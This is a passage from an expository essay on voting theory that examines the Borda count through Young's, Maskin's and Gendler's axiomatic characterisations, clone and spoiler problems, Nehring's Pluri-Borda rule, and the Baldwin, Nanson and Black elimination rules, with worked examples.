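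The Borda count elects A, with 11 points to C's 10 and B's 6. Each candidate gets 6 points from the first group, so that group doesn't affect the result. Supporters of C will object that four of those six voters prefer C to A, and that these real preferences shouldn't be discarded. A defender of the Borda count can reply that equally large majorities of the group prefer A to B and B to C, so its votes against A are balanced by its votes for A. They disagree about whether a cycle provides evidence about any one pair of candidates in it. Young's axioms imply that it doesn't, but someone who believes that majorities should decide each pair has no reason to accept those axioms.

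Young and Levenglick respond by keeping consistency but applying it to whole rankings. Their rules return one or more complete rankings, and if two groups of voters have any of these in common, the combined group must return exactly the ones they share. This form of consistency is compatible with Condorcet's principle. Only Kemeny's rule satisfies it together with neutrality and a suitable version of that principle. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible.

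In the nine-voter example, Kemeny's rule returns ABC, BCA and CAB for the first group and ACB for the second. The groups have no complete ranking in common, so consistency for rankings does not apply, and the rule can return CAB for all nine voters. A then loses in the combined group despite winning in both smaller groups. A committee that finds this unacceptable needs a rule that satisfies consistency for winners, but under such a rule a Condorcet winner will sometimes lose.

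Zwicker (2018) studied relatives of Kemeny's rule that sort candidates into ordered groups, and found that with three or more groups, the cyclic part of the margins makes the problem computationally hard. Goto and Nakada prove that procedures that repeatedly eliminate candidates with low Borda scores also violate consistency. They use a weaker version of consistency that covers only the eliminations in each round.

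### When districts send in rankings

Consistency applies only when the groups agree on something, but many organisations combine results from branches or districts that disagree. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) studies a much stronger property called representative consistency. It requires that if we apply the rule in each district, replace every voter's ballot with their district's ranking, and apply the rule again, we get the same result as a direct count, however the district boundaries are drawn.

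The Borda count doesn't have this property. Take four copies of the five-voter profile, so that 12 voters have the ranking ABC and 8 have BCA. A direct count gives B 28 points, A 24 and C 8. Now divide the voters into four districts of five:

| Districts | Ballots in each | District ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 districts | 4 ABC, 1 BCA | A, B, C |
| 1 district | 5 BCA | B, C, A |

Suppose 20 voters are divided into four districts of five. Three districts each have four voters who rank the candidates ABC and one who ranks them BCA, while all five voters in the fourth rank them BCA. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, the first three districts return the ranking ABC and the fourth returns BCA. If each district's ranking counts five times, once per voter, A wins with 30 points to B's 25 and C's 5. If the same voters were divided so that every district had three ABC voters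 and two BCA voters, each district would return BAC and B would win. Whoever draws the boundaries can therefore change the winner, even with districts of equal size.

An organiser can avoid the problem by asking each district for its point totals instead of its ranking. Added together, these give the same totals as a direct count, wherever the district boundaries are drawn.

This weakness is no reason to prefer another standard rule. Mori proves that with four or more candidates, no limit on the number of voters, and ties allowed in voters' rankings, no social welfare function satisfies representative consistency, the Pareto principle, anonymity and neutrality together. With three candidates or fewer, two rules satisfy all four conditions, but they are hardly usable. One puts every candidate with at least one first place in a tie at the top, then repeats this with the remaining candidates,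 so a single voter out of a million can force a tie for first place. Mori finds the same impossibility for three or more candidates even when voters report preferences over lotteries, which carry information about strength of preference.

### Ranking people by the performance of their groups

Sometimes the task is to rank individuals using a ranking of the groups they belong to. For example, a coach may know how well different line-ups performed, and a hiring committee may know which journals published co-authored papers. Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, extend the Borda count to this problem.

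In one example, three researchers publish in journals J1, J2 and J3, listed from best to worst. A paper earns each of its authors one point for every journal ranked below the one it appeared in.

| Authors | Papers in J1 (2 points) | Papers in J2 (1 point) | Papers in J3 (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob and Charlie | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
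| Charlie alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bob has 7 points, Alice 5 and Charlie 3.

Another reasonable way to extend the rule is to score each paper by the number of papers in lower journals minus the number in higher ones. Alice would then come ahead of Bob, whose three papers in J3 would lower his score. Suzuki and colleagues compare four versions and find that only the one based on the number of lower journals is consistent. They call a version consistent if, whenever two records use the same number of quality levels and x is at least as high as y in both, x is also at least as high as y when the records are merged level by level.

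Suzuki and colleagues add four more axioms to characterise their rule. The first, neutrality, requires the rule to treat all individuals alike. The second says that a paper in the lowest journal must not affect its authors' positions. The third says that moving one paper up by one level must not take an author from strictly behind a colleague to strictly ahead. The fourth is based on Farkas and Nitzan's 1979 proof that the ordinary Borda winner is the candidate who needs the fewest swaps between neighbours to reach the top of every ballot. In the five-voter example, B needs 3 swaps, A needs 4 and C needs 8. The axiom requires the rule to agree with a similar count of swaps in simple cases, where each level contains one group and the two individuals being compared belong to the same number of groups.

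A committee that uses this rule rewards quantity as well as quality. Three papers in J2 count for more than one in J1, and every co-author gets full credit for a joint paper.

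## Judging the rule by independence, spoilers and strength of preference

Young's axioms compare different groups of voters, while independence conditions apply to a fixed group and restrict which changes to its ballots may alter the order of two candidates in the combined ranking. Under Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the order of x and y may change only if some voter changes how they rank x against y.

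The usual argument for this condition is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin illustrates the point with an example loosely modelled on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |

Trump wins under plurality voting with 40 percent of the first-place votes, although 60 percent of the voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich would win with 60 percent. No voter would have changed how they rank Kasich against Trump, so a rule that satisfies Arrow's condition must rank those two the same way in both cases.

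The Borda count passes this test. Per hundred voters, Kasich leads Trump by 135 points to 115 before the change and by 160 to 140 after it. But the Borda count violates Arrow's condition in other cases, and Maskin argues that in those cases the condition is at fault.

### When z moves, x and y change places

Maskin's main example has two groups of voters. Only the ballots of the smaller group change, and the scores are per hundred voters:

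| | 45 voters | 55 voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | x, z, y | y, x, z | 145 | 110 | 45 |
| After | x, y, z | y, x, z | 145 | 155 | 0 |

No voter changes their ranking of x relative to y, yet the winner changes from x to y. Maskin points out that z takes no first places from y, because nobody ranks z first. He also thinks the position of z is relevant. A voter who ranks the candidates x, z, y places another candidate between x and y, which suggests a fairly strong preference for x over y. The ranking x, y, z doesn't suggest this.

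He therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified independence of irrelevant alternatives, or MIIA. If each voter ranks x and y in the same order in two profiles, with the same number of candidates between them, MIIA requires the social order of x and y to be the same in both profiles. In the 45/55 example, the number of candidates between x and y changes from one to zero on 45 ballots, so MIIA allows the result to change.

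The Borda count satisfies MIIA because a ballot that ranks x above y adds one point to x's lead for each place x is above y. Plurality violates it because in the primary example Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump, yet his position affects which of them ranks higher. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, also violates it. Suppose Rubio has 35 percent of the voters and Kasich has 25. Kasich is eliminated first, and Trump then beats Rubio. But if Rubio's supporters move him to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich wins outright with 60 percent.

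### Why a candidate in between is evidence

Maskin makes the argument about strength of preference precise with one assumption, called exchangeability. An observer doesn't know how much utility a voter would get from each candidate, but has no reason to treat the candidates differently. For any three utilities, such as 10, 6 and 1, the observer considers every way of assigning them to candidates x, y and z equally likely.

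Suppose the voter prefers x to y. If z is between them, x has value 10 and y has value 1, a gap of 9. If z is below both, the gap is 10 − 6 = 4, and if z is above both, it is 6 − 1 = 5. Exchangeability makes the same three values equally likely in each case, so the expected gap between x and y, averaged over all possible values, is larger when z is between them.

With three candidates, the expected gap with z in between is the sum of the other two expected gaps, as in 9 = 4 + 5, so it is twice their average. Similarly, the Borda count gives x a lead of two points when z is in between and one point otherwise. But the assumption doesn't imply that the gaps with z above and z below are equal. Maskin says that an observer who knows nothing else cannot compare them.

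Maskin objects to asking voters how strongly they feel, because we can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but have no similar test for strength of preference. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two candidates.

Exchangeability is hard to believe once the candidates are named, because everyone then knows something about them. Maskin defends it on the grounds that a group normally chooses its voting rule before it knows who will stand, when any candidate could turn out to have any role. This defence is weaker if people nominate candidates with the rule in mind.

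### Maskin's theorem

The theorem, published in 2025, is that a continuous social welfare function satisfies unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency if and only if it is the Borda count. Voters submit strict rankings, and Maskin treats the electorate as a continuum, so that any share of the voters can hold any ranking. Continuity is the condition that rules out scoring rules with separate tie-breaks. Two others need explaining:

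- **Positive responsiveness:** if x rises or y falls on some ballots and nothing else changes, x must not fall relative to y in the result. If x and y were tied and a positive share of voters switched from preferring y to preferring x, x must now be strictly ahead.
- **Ranking consistency:** if separate groups of voters all produce the same social ranking, without ties, the candidate at the top of it must also come first when the groups combine.

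Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's consistency, which applies whenever the groups have a winner in common. Maskin finds that nearly every standard method satisfies ranking consistency, including instant-runoff voting and Kemeny's rule. Most of these methods also satisfy the other conditions, so MIIA separates the Borda count from them.

### The proof for a Condorcet cycle

The case where every ballot is ABC, BCA or CAB shows the central idea. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, A and B must tie. As in Young's proof, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A changes only which voters hold which ballots. If A came ahead of B, then by neutrality and anonymity B would come ahead of C and C ahead of A, a cycle that no ranking can contain. The same argument rules out B coming ahead of A.

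A is directly above B on ABC and CAB ballots, while B is above A on BCA ballots, with C in between. By MIIA and anonymity, the order of A and B therefore depends only on the combined share of ABC and CAB ballots. A and B tie when that share is two thirds, so by positive responsiveness A is ahead when it is larger and B is ahead when it is smaller.

The Borda count has the same threshold. If a share s of the voters rank A directly above B and the rest rank B two places above A, A's lead per voter is s − 2(1 − s) = 3s − 2, which is positive when s exceeds 2/3. The proof uses the three-way tie to derive, rather than assume, that a gap of two places should count twice as much as a gap of one.

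The five-voter example, with three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, belongs to this domain. A is directly above B on 60 percent of the ballots, which is less than two thirds, so B must finish ahead. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, proves that for any finite number of voters, not just a continuum, only the Borda count satisfies MIIA, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle when the ballots come from such a cycle. Anyone who wants A to win must give up one of these conditions or accept a method that sometimes returns no ranking, as majority rule does when there is a cycle.

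On these ballots, the order of two candidates also determines how many places separate them. MIIA and Arrow's original condition are therefore equivalent, and the Borda count satisfies both.

For three candidates and unrestricted ballots, Maskin shows that every Borda tie between x and y is a mixture of four simple ones:

| Voters who prefer x to y | Voters who prefer y to x |
|---|---|
| 2/3, by one place | 1/3, by two places |
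| 1/3, by two places | 2/3, by one place |
| 1/2, by two places | 1/2, by two places |
| 1/2, by one place | 1/2, by one place |

Symmetry forces a tie in each of the four profiles. Ranking consistency can't combine them directly, because it applies only to rankings without ties. Maskin changes each profile slightly so that all four produce the ranking x, y, z, and x then comes first when they are combined. Changing them in the other direction puts y first. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity implies that x and y tie. Every Borda tie is therefore a tie under the unknown rule, and positive responsiveness settles the remaining cases. An induction extends the result to more candidates.

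### Dropping one condition at a time

Maskin gives examples of other rules that become possible when one condition goes:

| Condition dropped | A rule that satisfies the others |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority rule on each pair, which produces cycles for some profiles |
| MIIA | Runoff voting or instant-runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Weighted Borda count |
| Neutrality | Borda count with an extra point per ballot for one candidate |
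| Positive responsiveness | A complete tie, whatever the ballots |
| Ranking consistency | A three-candidate rule found by Gendler |

The weighted Borda count satisfies MIIA because each ballot increases the lead of whichever of x and y it ranks higher by its weight times the number of places between them. If the three ABC voters in the five-voter example had weight 2 and the others weight 1, A would win by 12 points to 10. Such weights make sense for shareholders, whose votes depend on how many shares they own. Maskin leaves open which other rules become possible when both anonymity and neutrality are dropped.

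Maskin's example doesn't show that the theorem needs continuity, because it also violates MIIA. With twelve voters, of whom 3 rank the candidates xzy, 5 yzx, 2 xyz and 2 zxy, all three candidates tie with 12 points. Maskin suggests a rule that differs from the Borda count only at profiles with these proportions and at relabelled versions of them. Suppose this rule breaks the tie between x and y. If the two zxy voters now move z to the bottom, the gap between x and y stays the same on every ballot, so MIIA requires the same winner between them. But the new profile isn't one of the exceptions, so the rule returns the Borda tie. Maskin suspects that a version of the theorem for strict social preferences holds without continuity.

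### Three candidates are a special case

Gendler's three-candidate rule shows why Maskin needs ranking consistency. It divides the ballots into two cycles, one containing ABC, BCA and CAB and the other containing ACB, CBA and BAC. It calculates Borda scores for each cycle, multiplies them by (2 + the cycle's share of the voters), and adds the results. A ballot therefore counts for slightly more if many other ballots are in the same cycle.

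With 31 voters, of whom 19 rank the candidates ABC, 8 BCA and 4 BAC, the calculation is:

| | Voters | Multiplier | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC cycle | 27 | 2 + 27/31 | 38 | 35 |
| ACB cycle | 4 | 2 + 4/31 | 4 | 8 |
| Ordinary Borda score | 31 | | 42 | 43 |
| Gendler's score | 31 | | 117.6 | 117.5 |

B wins the Borda count by one point, but A wins under Gendler's rule. Gendler proves that the rule satisfies unrestricted domain, modified independence of irrelevant alternatives (MIIA), anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto principle and positive responsiveness, and that it can contradict the Borda count in any sufficiently large electorate.

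Such a rule satisfies MIIA even though its multipliers depend on complete ballots, because with three candidates the gap between A and B determines the cycle. If A is one place above B or two places below, the ballot belongs to the ABC cycle, and otherwise it belongs to the ACB cycle. This no longer works with a fourth candidate, because when A and B are two places apart, the candidate between them could be either C or D.

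Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with four or more candidates and finitely many voters, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda count, the reversed Borda count and the rule that always declares a complete tie. Adding the Pareto principle leaves only the Borda count. The result does not require ranking consistency or continuity, so for most practical elections it is stronger than Maskin's.

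The proof collects cases in which two candidates must tie. Suppose three voters cast the ballots ADCB, CDBA and BDAC. A is three places above B on the first ballot, one place below on the second and two places below on the third. The comparisons of B with C and of C with A have the same three gaps, but on different ballots. By MIIA, anonymity and neutrality, all three comparisons must have the same outcome. They can't all be wins or all be losses, because that would make a cycle, so A, B and C tie. By MIIA, any two candidates with those gaps must also tie.

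Gendler combines ties like this one until every Borda tie is a forced tie. He then proves that all negative differences in Borda score must lead to the same outcome, whatever their size. If that outcome is a loss, the rule is the Borda count. If it is a win, the rule is the reverse of the Borda count, and if it is a tie, all candidates always tie.

With infinitely many voters, the same four conditions still imply that only the difference in Borda scores matters, but a candidate may win with one positive lead and lose with another. Gendler uses the axiom of choice to construct a rule under which a candidate wins with an average lead of 1 point per voter but loses with an average lead of √2, though nobody could carry out such a count. A condition called measurability excludes these rules, and either positive responsiveness or the Pareto principle guarantees it.

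Gendler also considers a weaker condition, which he calls transitive anonymity, where voters have equal influence but need not be fully interchangeable. An election in equal-sized constituencies can meet this condition, although the result may depend on which voters share a constituency. Gendler (2024), in *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs*, studies the condition for three candidates and ballots from a single Condorcet cycle. In this setting, rules other than the Borda count exist only if the number of voters is not a multiple of three, and even those rules are very close to the Borda count. His 2025 paper describes the case of four or more candidates as future work.

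### Does MIIA rule out spoilers?

Maskin claims that modified independence of irrelevant alternatives (MIIA) rules out spoilers, and under his definition he is right. He keeps the list of candidates fixed and treats a candidate who doesn't stand as ranked last by every voter. Candidate S is a spoiler for x if x beats y when everyone ranks S last, but y beats x after some voters move S to first place and change nothing else. S is not between x and y on any ballot before or after the move, so under MIIA the move can't affect their order.

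The definition leaves out candidates who enter in the middle of a ballot. In the five-voter example, B wins only because C stands. Every voter ranks C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse copy of B. B and C are therefore clones, which are candidates who are next to each other on every ballot. A clone takes first places from the candidate it resembles under plurality, but a weaker clone helps that candidate under the Borda count, because it widens the candidate's lead on ballots that rank a rival below both.

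More clones help more. Suppose p voters rank A first, then B, then k weaker copies of B, while q voters rank B first, then the copies, then A. Each of the p voters gives A a lead of 1 point over B, and each of the q voters gives B a lead of k + 1. B therefore beats A whenever

q(k + 1) > p.

In the five-voter example, one copy is enough because 2 × 2 > 3. If only 10 percent of the voters prefer B, eight copies produce a tie and nine make B the winner. A minority of any size can win this way if it can nominate enough copies and the other voters rank them sincerely.

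Under the Borda count, a candidate can help a similar one by taking the places just below it on voters' ballots, which pushes rivals further down. This is a serious weakness in an election where parties choose how many candidates to run. It is unavoidable under Maskin's axioms, since only the Borda count satisfies them. One of those axioms, MIIA, prevents a candidate from hurting a similar one by splitting its first places, but still allows this kind of help.

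### Nehring's criticism and the Pluri-Borda rule

Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, considers the Borda count unreliable for this reason. In his example, a majority prefers project b to project a, and someone then adds variants of a that everyone considers slightly worse than a. The real choice is therefore still between a and b, but with enough variants, a wins the Borda count.

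According to Nehring, if the descriptions show that the new options are trivial variants of a, such as the same project with a few pennies thrown away, their positions on the ballots add no information. Any voter who prefers a to b, even weakly, would also rank the variants above b. If the options are only labels and some voters put several of them between a and b, that might be slight evidence of a strong preference, but Nehring doubts that it should overturn a large majority.

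Exchangeability fails in his first situation. Maskin's inference may still be correct on average over all the elections in which a group will use the rule. But when voters and organisers can see that one option is a copy of another, they know the average is a poor guide to this election.

Nehring keeps the idea of adding up majority margins. He proves that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a candidate if some other candidate has a larger margin against every possible opponent, counting a candidate's margin against itself as zero. But he objects to giving every opponent equal weight, so his Pluri-Borda rule weights each opponent by its number of first places. A candidate's score then measures how often a randomly chosen voter prefers it to the favourite of another randomly chosen voter.

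In the five-voter example, A has weight 3, B has weight 2 and C has weight 0. A's margin of +1 over B gives A 2 points, while B's margin of −1 against A gives B −3. A wins, and C has no effect on the order of A and B. The rule also changes the result of the Stanford Encyclopedia's 21-voter example, where B wins the Borda count because of its large margin over D. Nobody ranks D first, so D has no weight under this rule, and the Condorcet winner C beats B by 47 to 34.

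A candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival has no first places and therefore no weight, so inferior copies are no longer a problem. With three candidates, the rule also passes Maskin's spoiler test. A candidate who is always first or last has the same margin against both of the others, so its weight can't change their order, except that they tie if everyone ranks it first. MIIA is therefore stronger than necessary to prevent such spoilers. Maskin makes the same complaint about Arrow's condition.

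### What a defender can reply

The Pluri-Borda rule has costs of its own, which Nehring acknowledges. Nine voters are enough to show them:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The weights of A, B and C are 5, 2 and 2. A has margins of +1 over both B and C, for a score of 2 + 2 = 4. B has margins of −1 against A and +5 against C, for a score of −5 + 10 = 5. B wins, although a majority ranks A first. B and C are next to each other on every ballot, and without C, A would win by 5 votes to 4. So the rule protects against copies that nobody ranks first, but not against clones in general.

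If the two CBA voters decide they like B best and switch to BCA, C loses its weight and A wins by 4 to −5. B has lost the election by moving up on two ballots. Nehring argues that this is reasonable because the change also shows that C has become irrelevant. Many voters would find the result hard to accept, and it can't happen under the Borda count, where B wins by 11 points to 10 before the change and by 13 to 10 after it.

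A defender can also say that Nehring's criticism assumes we know which candidates are copies. If C in the five-voter example is a serious candidate with a different programme, two voters have ranked A below two distinct alternatives, and it is reasonable to count that against A. We can't tell this case from a planted copy by the ballots alone. The Pluri-Borda rule ignores C in both cases, so it may discard real information.

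The best reply, I would have to say on the defender's behalf, is practical: control the list of candidates before the vote.

An organiser can limit how many candidates each party nominates, or merge near-identical options into one. This works well for a committee that controls its own agenda and less well for a public election, where refusing a nomination may be unfair or illegal.

After the count, anyone with the ballots can delete each candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival, then recount to check whether such candidates affected the result. In the 21-voter example, every voter ranks D below B, and without D the scores are 24 for C, 23 for B and 16 for A, so C wins instead of B. The organisers then have to judge whether D was a real alternative. If they deleted such candidates automatically, they would be using a different rule, one that violates MIIA.

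## Electing the majority's candidate by removing those below average

Letting an organiser choose which candidates to delete after seeing the ballots gives the organiser too much discretion. A fixed rule can instead delete candidates by Borda score. Such rules suit someone who likes Borda scores but won't accept the defeat of a Condorcet winner.

### Four procedures

Edward Nanson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, published the best-known elimination rule in 1882. Joseph Baldwin described a slower version in 1926, and the economist Duncan Black proposed a rule without elimination in 1958.

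- **Baldwin:** remove the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recount and repeat.
- **Strict Nanson:** remove every candidate strictly below the average score, recount and repeat.
- **Nanson:** remove every candidate at or below the average, recount and repeat.
- **Black:** elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the Borda winner.

Each recount treats the ballots as if they listed only the remaining candidates. The three elimination rules stop when all the remaining candidates have the same score, and those candidates share first place. Candidates who last longer rank higher, and those eliminated in the same round tie.

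In the five-voter example, A has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2, and the average is 5. All three elimination rules remove C. A then has 3 points and B has 2, so A wins. In centred scores, removing C takes away B's margin of 5 over C and A's margin of 1, which leaves B with −1 and A with +1. Black's rule elects A at once.

Officials need to go through the ballots only once if they record the pairwise table. To recount, they cross out the removed candidate's row and column and add up the rows again. The Borda totals alone aren't enough to do this. The section on checking a tally gives an alternative five-voter profile with the same totals, but in that profile B wins after C is removed.

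### Why a Condorcet winner survives every round

A Condorcet winner beats each of its rivals, so it still beats each remaining rival after any removal. Its score is therefore above average in every round, and none of the three elimination rules can remove it.

Eliminating candidates by first-place votes does not guarantee that the Condorcet winner is elected. In the version of Maskin's primary example where Rubio has 35 percent of first places and Kasich has 25, instant-runoff voting removes Kasich first, although he beats each of the others head-to-head. Per hundred voters, the Borda scores are 125 for Kasich, 105 for Trump and 70 for Rubio, so Baldwin's rule removes Rubio, and Kasich then beats Trump by 60 to 40. Goto and Nakada credit John Smith with proving in 1973 that, among elimination procedures that award points for each place in a ranking, only those that use Borda scores always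 elect the Condorcet winner.

### Where the rules disagree

The four rules can elect different candidates when there is no Condorcet winner:

| Ballots | Baldwin | Strict Nanson | Nanson | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ACB, 5 BAC, 3 CAB, 5 CBA | A | C | C | C |
| 2 ABC, 1 BCA, 2 CAB | C | C | A | A |
| 3 ABC, 1 BCA, 4 CAB | C | C | C | A |

The 17-voter profile in the top row comes from *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024). A has 16 points, B has 15 and C has 20, and the average is 17. Baldwin's rule removes only B, and A then beats C by 9 to 8. Both Nanson rules remove A and B together, so A never faces C alone.

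With the five voters in the middle row, the scores are 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so C is exactly average. Nanson's rule removes both B and C. The strict version and Baldwin's rule remove only B, and C then beats A by 3 to 2.

The eight voters in the bottom row give A 10 points, B 5 and C 9. C beats A by 5 to 3 but ties with B at 4 to 4, so there is no Condorcet winner and Black's rule elects A. If the BCA voter swapped B and C, C would become the Condorcet winner and Black's rule would elect C. The elimination rules elect C in both cases.

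The way ties for last place are handled can also change the winner under Baldwin's rule. Suppose nine voters cast 4 ABC, 2 BCA and 3 CAB ballots, so that A has 11 points while B and C have 8 each. If the organiser removes B alone, C beats A by 5 to 4. If the organiser removes C alone, or both, A wins. The rule in Goto and Nakada's *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (2026) removes everyone tied for last, which treats the candidates alike. Before the vote, the organiser should announce how ties will be handled.

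### The exact limit on removals

A rule that removes candidates faster than Nanson's will sometimes eliminate a Condorcet winner. Goto and Nakada prove this for all neutral rules whose removals depend only on the current Borda scores. They assume that copying the whole electorate changes nothing, and that each round removes at least the lowest scorers but never everyone, unless all the scores are equal. Such a rule always elects the Condorcet winner if and only if it never removes a candidate whose score is above the average.

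Borda scores don't show which of the above-average candidates is the Condorcet winner. If a rule removed one of these candidates based on the scores, it would also remove that candidate in any other election with scores in the same proportions, including one where that candidate is the Condorcet winner.

Baldwin's rule therefore removes the fewest candidates per round that these conditions allow, and Nanson's removes the most. Many rules lie between them, including strange ones such as using Baldwin's rule when an odd number of candidates remain and strict Nanson when the number is even. Goto and Nakada exclude these hybrids by requiring a rule to apply the same policy, in every round and every election, to all candidates on the same side of the average, except the lowest scorers. Under the axioms set out below, only Baldwin, strict Nanson and Nanson meet this requirement.

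### Giving up full consistency

All four rules violate consistency, as any rule that always elects Condorcet winners must. The five-voter example shows this if six voters join it, two each with the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. On their own, these six give every candidate 6 points, so all three tie. Consistency then requires the combined electorate to elect A alone, as the original five voters do. But the combined scores are 12 for A, 13 for B and 8 for C, and after C is eliminated, B beats A by 6 to 5. Black's rule also switches from A to B, because B is now the Condorcet winner.

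The six extra voters do not affect the Borda scores while all three candidates are present. Once C is removed, they reverse the result, because four of the six prefer B to A. Goto and Nakada's general proof for elimination rules uses a similar example.

Brandt and colleagues show that consistency conflicts with electing Condorcet winners with only five voters, rather than the nine in the earlier proof, if the rule treats all voters and all candidates alike. The ballots ABC and BAC must produce a tie between A and B. C can't win, because it would then still have to win after a CAB voter was added, even though A would beat both rivals. The cycle ABC, BCA, CAB must produce a three-way tie. Consistency therefore requires A and B to tie when all five ballots are combined, but A beats both B and C by 3 to 2.

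### Young's axioms, one round at a time

The weaker consistency that Goto and Nakada apply to each round's eliminations, called bottom consistency, has three parts:

- If both groups of voters put a candidate in last place, possibly with others, so does the combined group.
- A group in which all candidates tie has no effect on who comes last in the combined group.
- If both groups put the same set of candidates last, so does the combined group.

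The eleven-voter example satisfies this, since C leaves first with or without the six extra voters.

Another axiom, bottom independence, makes the procedure recursive. After the rule removes the last-placed candidates, it must rank the others as if the ballots had listed only them. Neutrality and cancellation are the same as in Young's theorem, but faithfulness is weaker and requires only that a lone voter's favourite survive the first round. Nanson's rule can't satisfy the full version, because on the single ballot ABC it removes B, whose score is exactly average, together with C. This ties B and C, although the voter prefers B.

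Goto and Nakada prove that any rule satisfying these five axioms removes, in each round, exactly the candidates whose Borda scores are at or below some cutoff, and that the cutoff is never above the average. The rule therefore always elects the Condorcet winner, even though none of the axioms is stated in terms of Borda scores or Condorcet winners.

The proof first shows, much as Young's does, that only the Borda scores can affect a removal. It then shows that an above-average candidate must survive. Suppose a rule removed B from the five-voter example, where the centred scores are +2 for A, +4 for B and −6 for C. By neutrality, it would also remove B if A and C swapped names. By bottom consistency, it would then remove B from the two electorates combined, where B has +8 and the others have −4 each. But weak faithfulness, together with the other axioms, requires a rule to keep a candidate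 who scores above all the others when the others are tied, so the rule cannot remove B.

### What separates the three elimination rules

Adding a stronger form of bottom consistency leaves only Baldwin's rule. This stronger axiom requires that if two groups share any last-placed candidates, the combined group puts exactly those candidates last. However, Baldwin's rule does badly on a companion axiom, survival consistency, which requires a candidate who survives the first round in both groups to survive it in the combined group, unless everyone ties.

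Suppose one branch of a society has the ballots of the 17-voter profile, and another has the same ballots with B and C swapped. Under Baldwin's rule, A wins the final contest in each branch by 9 to 8. When the branches combine, A has 32 points while B and C have 35 each, so Baldwin's rule eliminates A first. A also loses to each of the others by 18 to 16, which makes A the Condorcet loser of the whole society despite winning both branches. This can't happen under either Nanson rule. Their winners are never below average in any branch, and scores add up across branches, so a candidate who wins both is not below average overall, as a Condorcet loser always is.

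Survival consistency helps to characterise strict Nanson. The two Nanson rules differ in how they treat a candidate who ties every head-to-head contest. With the ballots ABC and BCA, A ties with both rivals and B beats C by 2 to 0. Nanson's rule removes A and C and elects B, while strict Nanson removes only C, leaving A and B tied for first place. Goto and Nakada's axioms stipulate that such a candidate must always be among the last under Nanson's rule, and never under strict Nanson unless everyone ties.

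A related difference concerns candidates who never lose a head-to-head contest and win at least one. Baldwin and strict Nanson always give them at least a share of first place. Nanson's rule does too with three candidates, but Brandt and colleagues have a counterexample with four:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | A, D, B, C |
| 1 | B, C, D, A |
| 1 | C, D, A, B |
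| 4 | C, D, B, A |

A beats B by 7 to 5 and ties with C and D. The Borda scores are 19 for A, C and D and 15 for B, so B is eliminated. Among the remaining three, A's score is exactly average, so Nanson's rule removes A and elects C, who lost to B by 7 to 5. Strict Nanson keeps A, who ties with C for first place.

In the opposite case, where a candidate never wins a head-to-head contest and loses at least one, both Nanson rules guarantee that the candidate finishes last or ties for last, but Baldwin's rule doesn't. Strict Nanson is the only one of the three rules with both guarantees, so it is the best choice for someone who cares most about head-to-head results.

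### Stopping after one round

The conflict with consistency arises only after the first removal, so a committee that wants a shortlist rather than a winner can stop there. The Borda mean rule approves every candidate above the average and rejects every one below it. If some candidates are exactly average, it returns every way of placing them in the two groups. In the five-voter example, it approves A and B and rejects C.

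Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, prove that this is the only rule for dividing candidates into two groups that satisfies neutrality and the following three axioms:

- **Reinforcement:** if two sets of voters have any division in common, the combined set returns exactly the divisions they share.
- **Faithfulness:** with one voter, the rule never approves a candidate while rejecting one whom the voter ranks higher.
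- **Quasi-Condorcet property:** a candidate who ties every head-to-head contest can go in either group without affecting the others.

Young and Levenglick used the same four axioms for Kemeny's rule, applied to rankings instead of divisions. Both rules also maximise agreement with the voters' pairwise preferences. For a division into approved and rejected candidates, the net agreement is the sum of the majority margins of approved candidates over rejected ones. This equals the sum of the approved candidates' centred scores, because the margins between approved candidates cancel out when the scores are added. Approving exactly the candidates with positive scores maximises this sum. In the example, approving A and B gives 2 + 4 = 6, while approving B alone gives 4.

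The shortlist always includes a Condorcet winner and never includes a Condorcet loser. But the committee can't control its size, and it can contain candidates who have no claim to win. If three voters all rank A first and B second out of five candidates, the rule approves both, even though everyone prefers A to B. Approving both is reasonable when teachers are dividing a class into beginners and advanced learners, as in Brandl and Peters's example. In an election, the committee still needs a way to choose from the shortlist.

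### The case for Black's rule

Black's rule is the easiest of the four to explain, but it combines two principles without a stated common reason. Young and Levenglick called it "somewhat ad hoc". Barberà and Bossert (2025) respond in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule* with what they believe is its first axiomatic characterisation.

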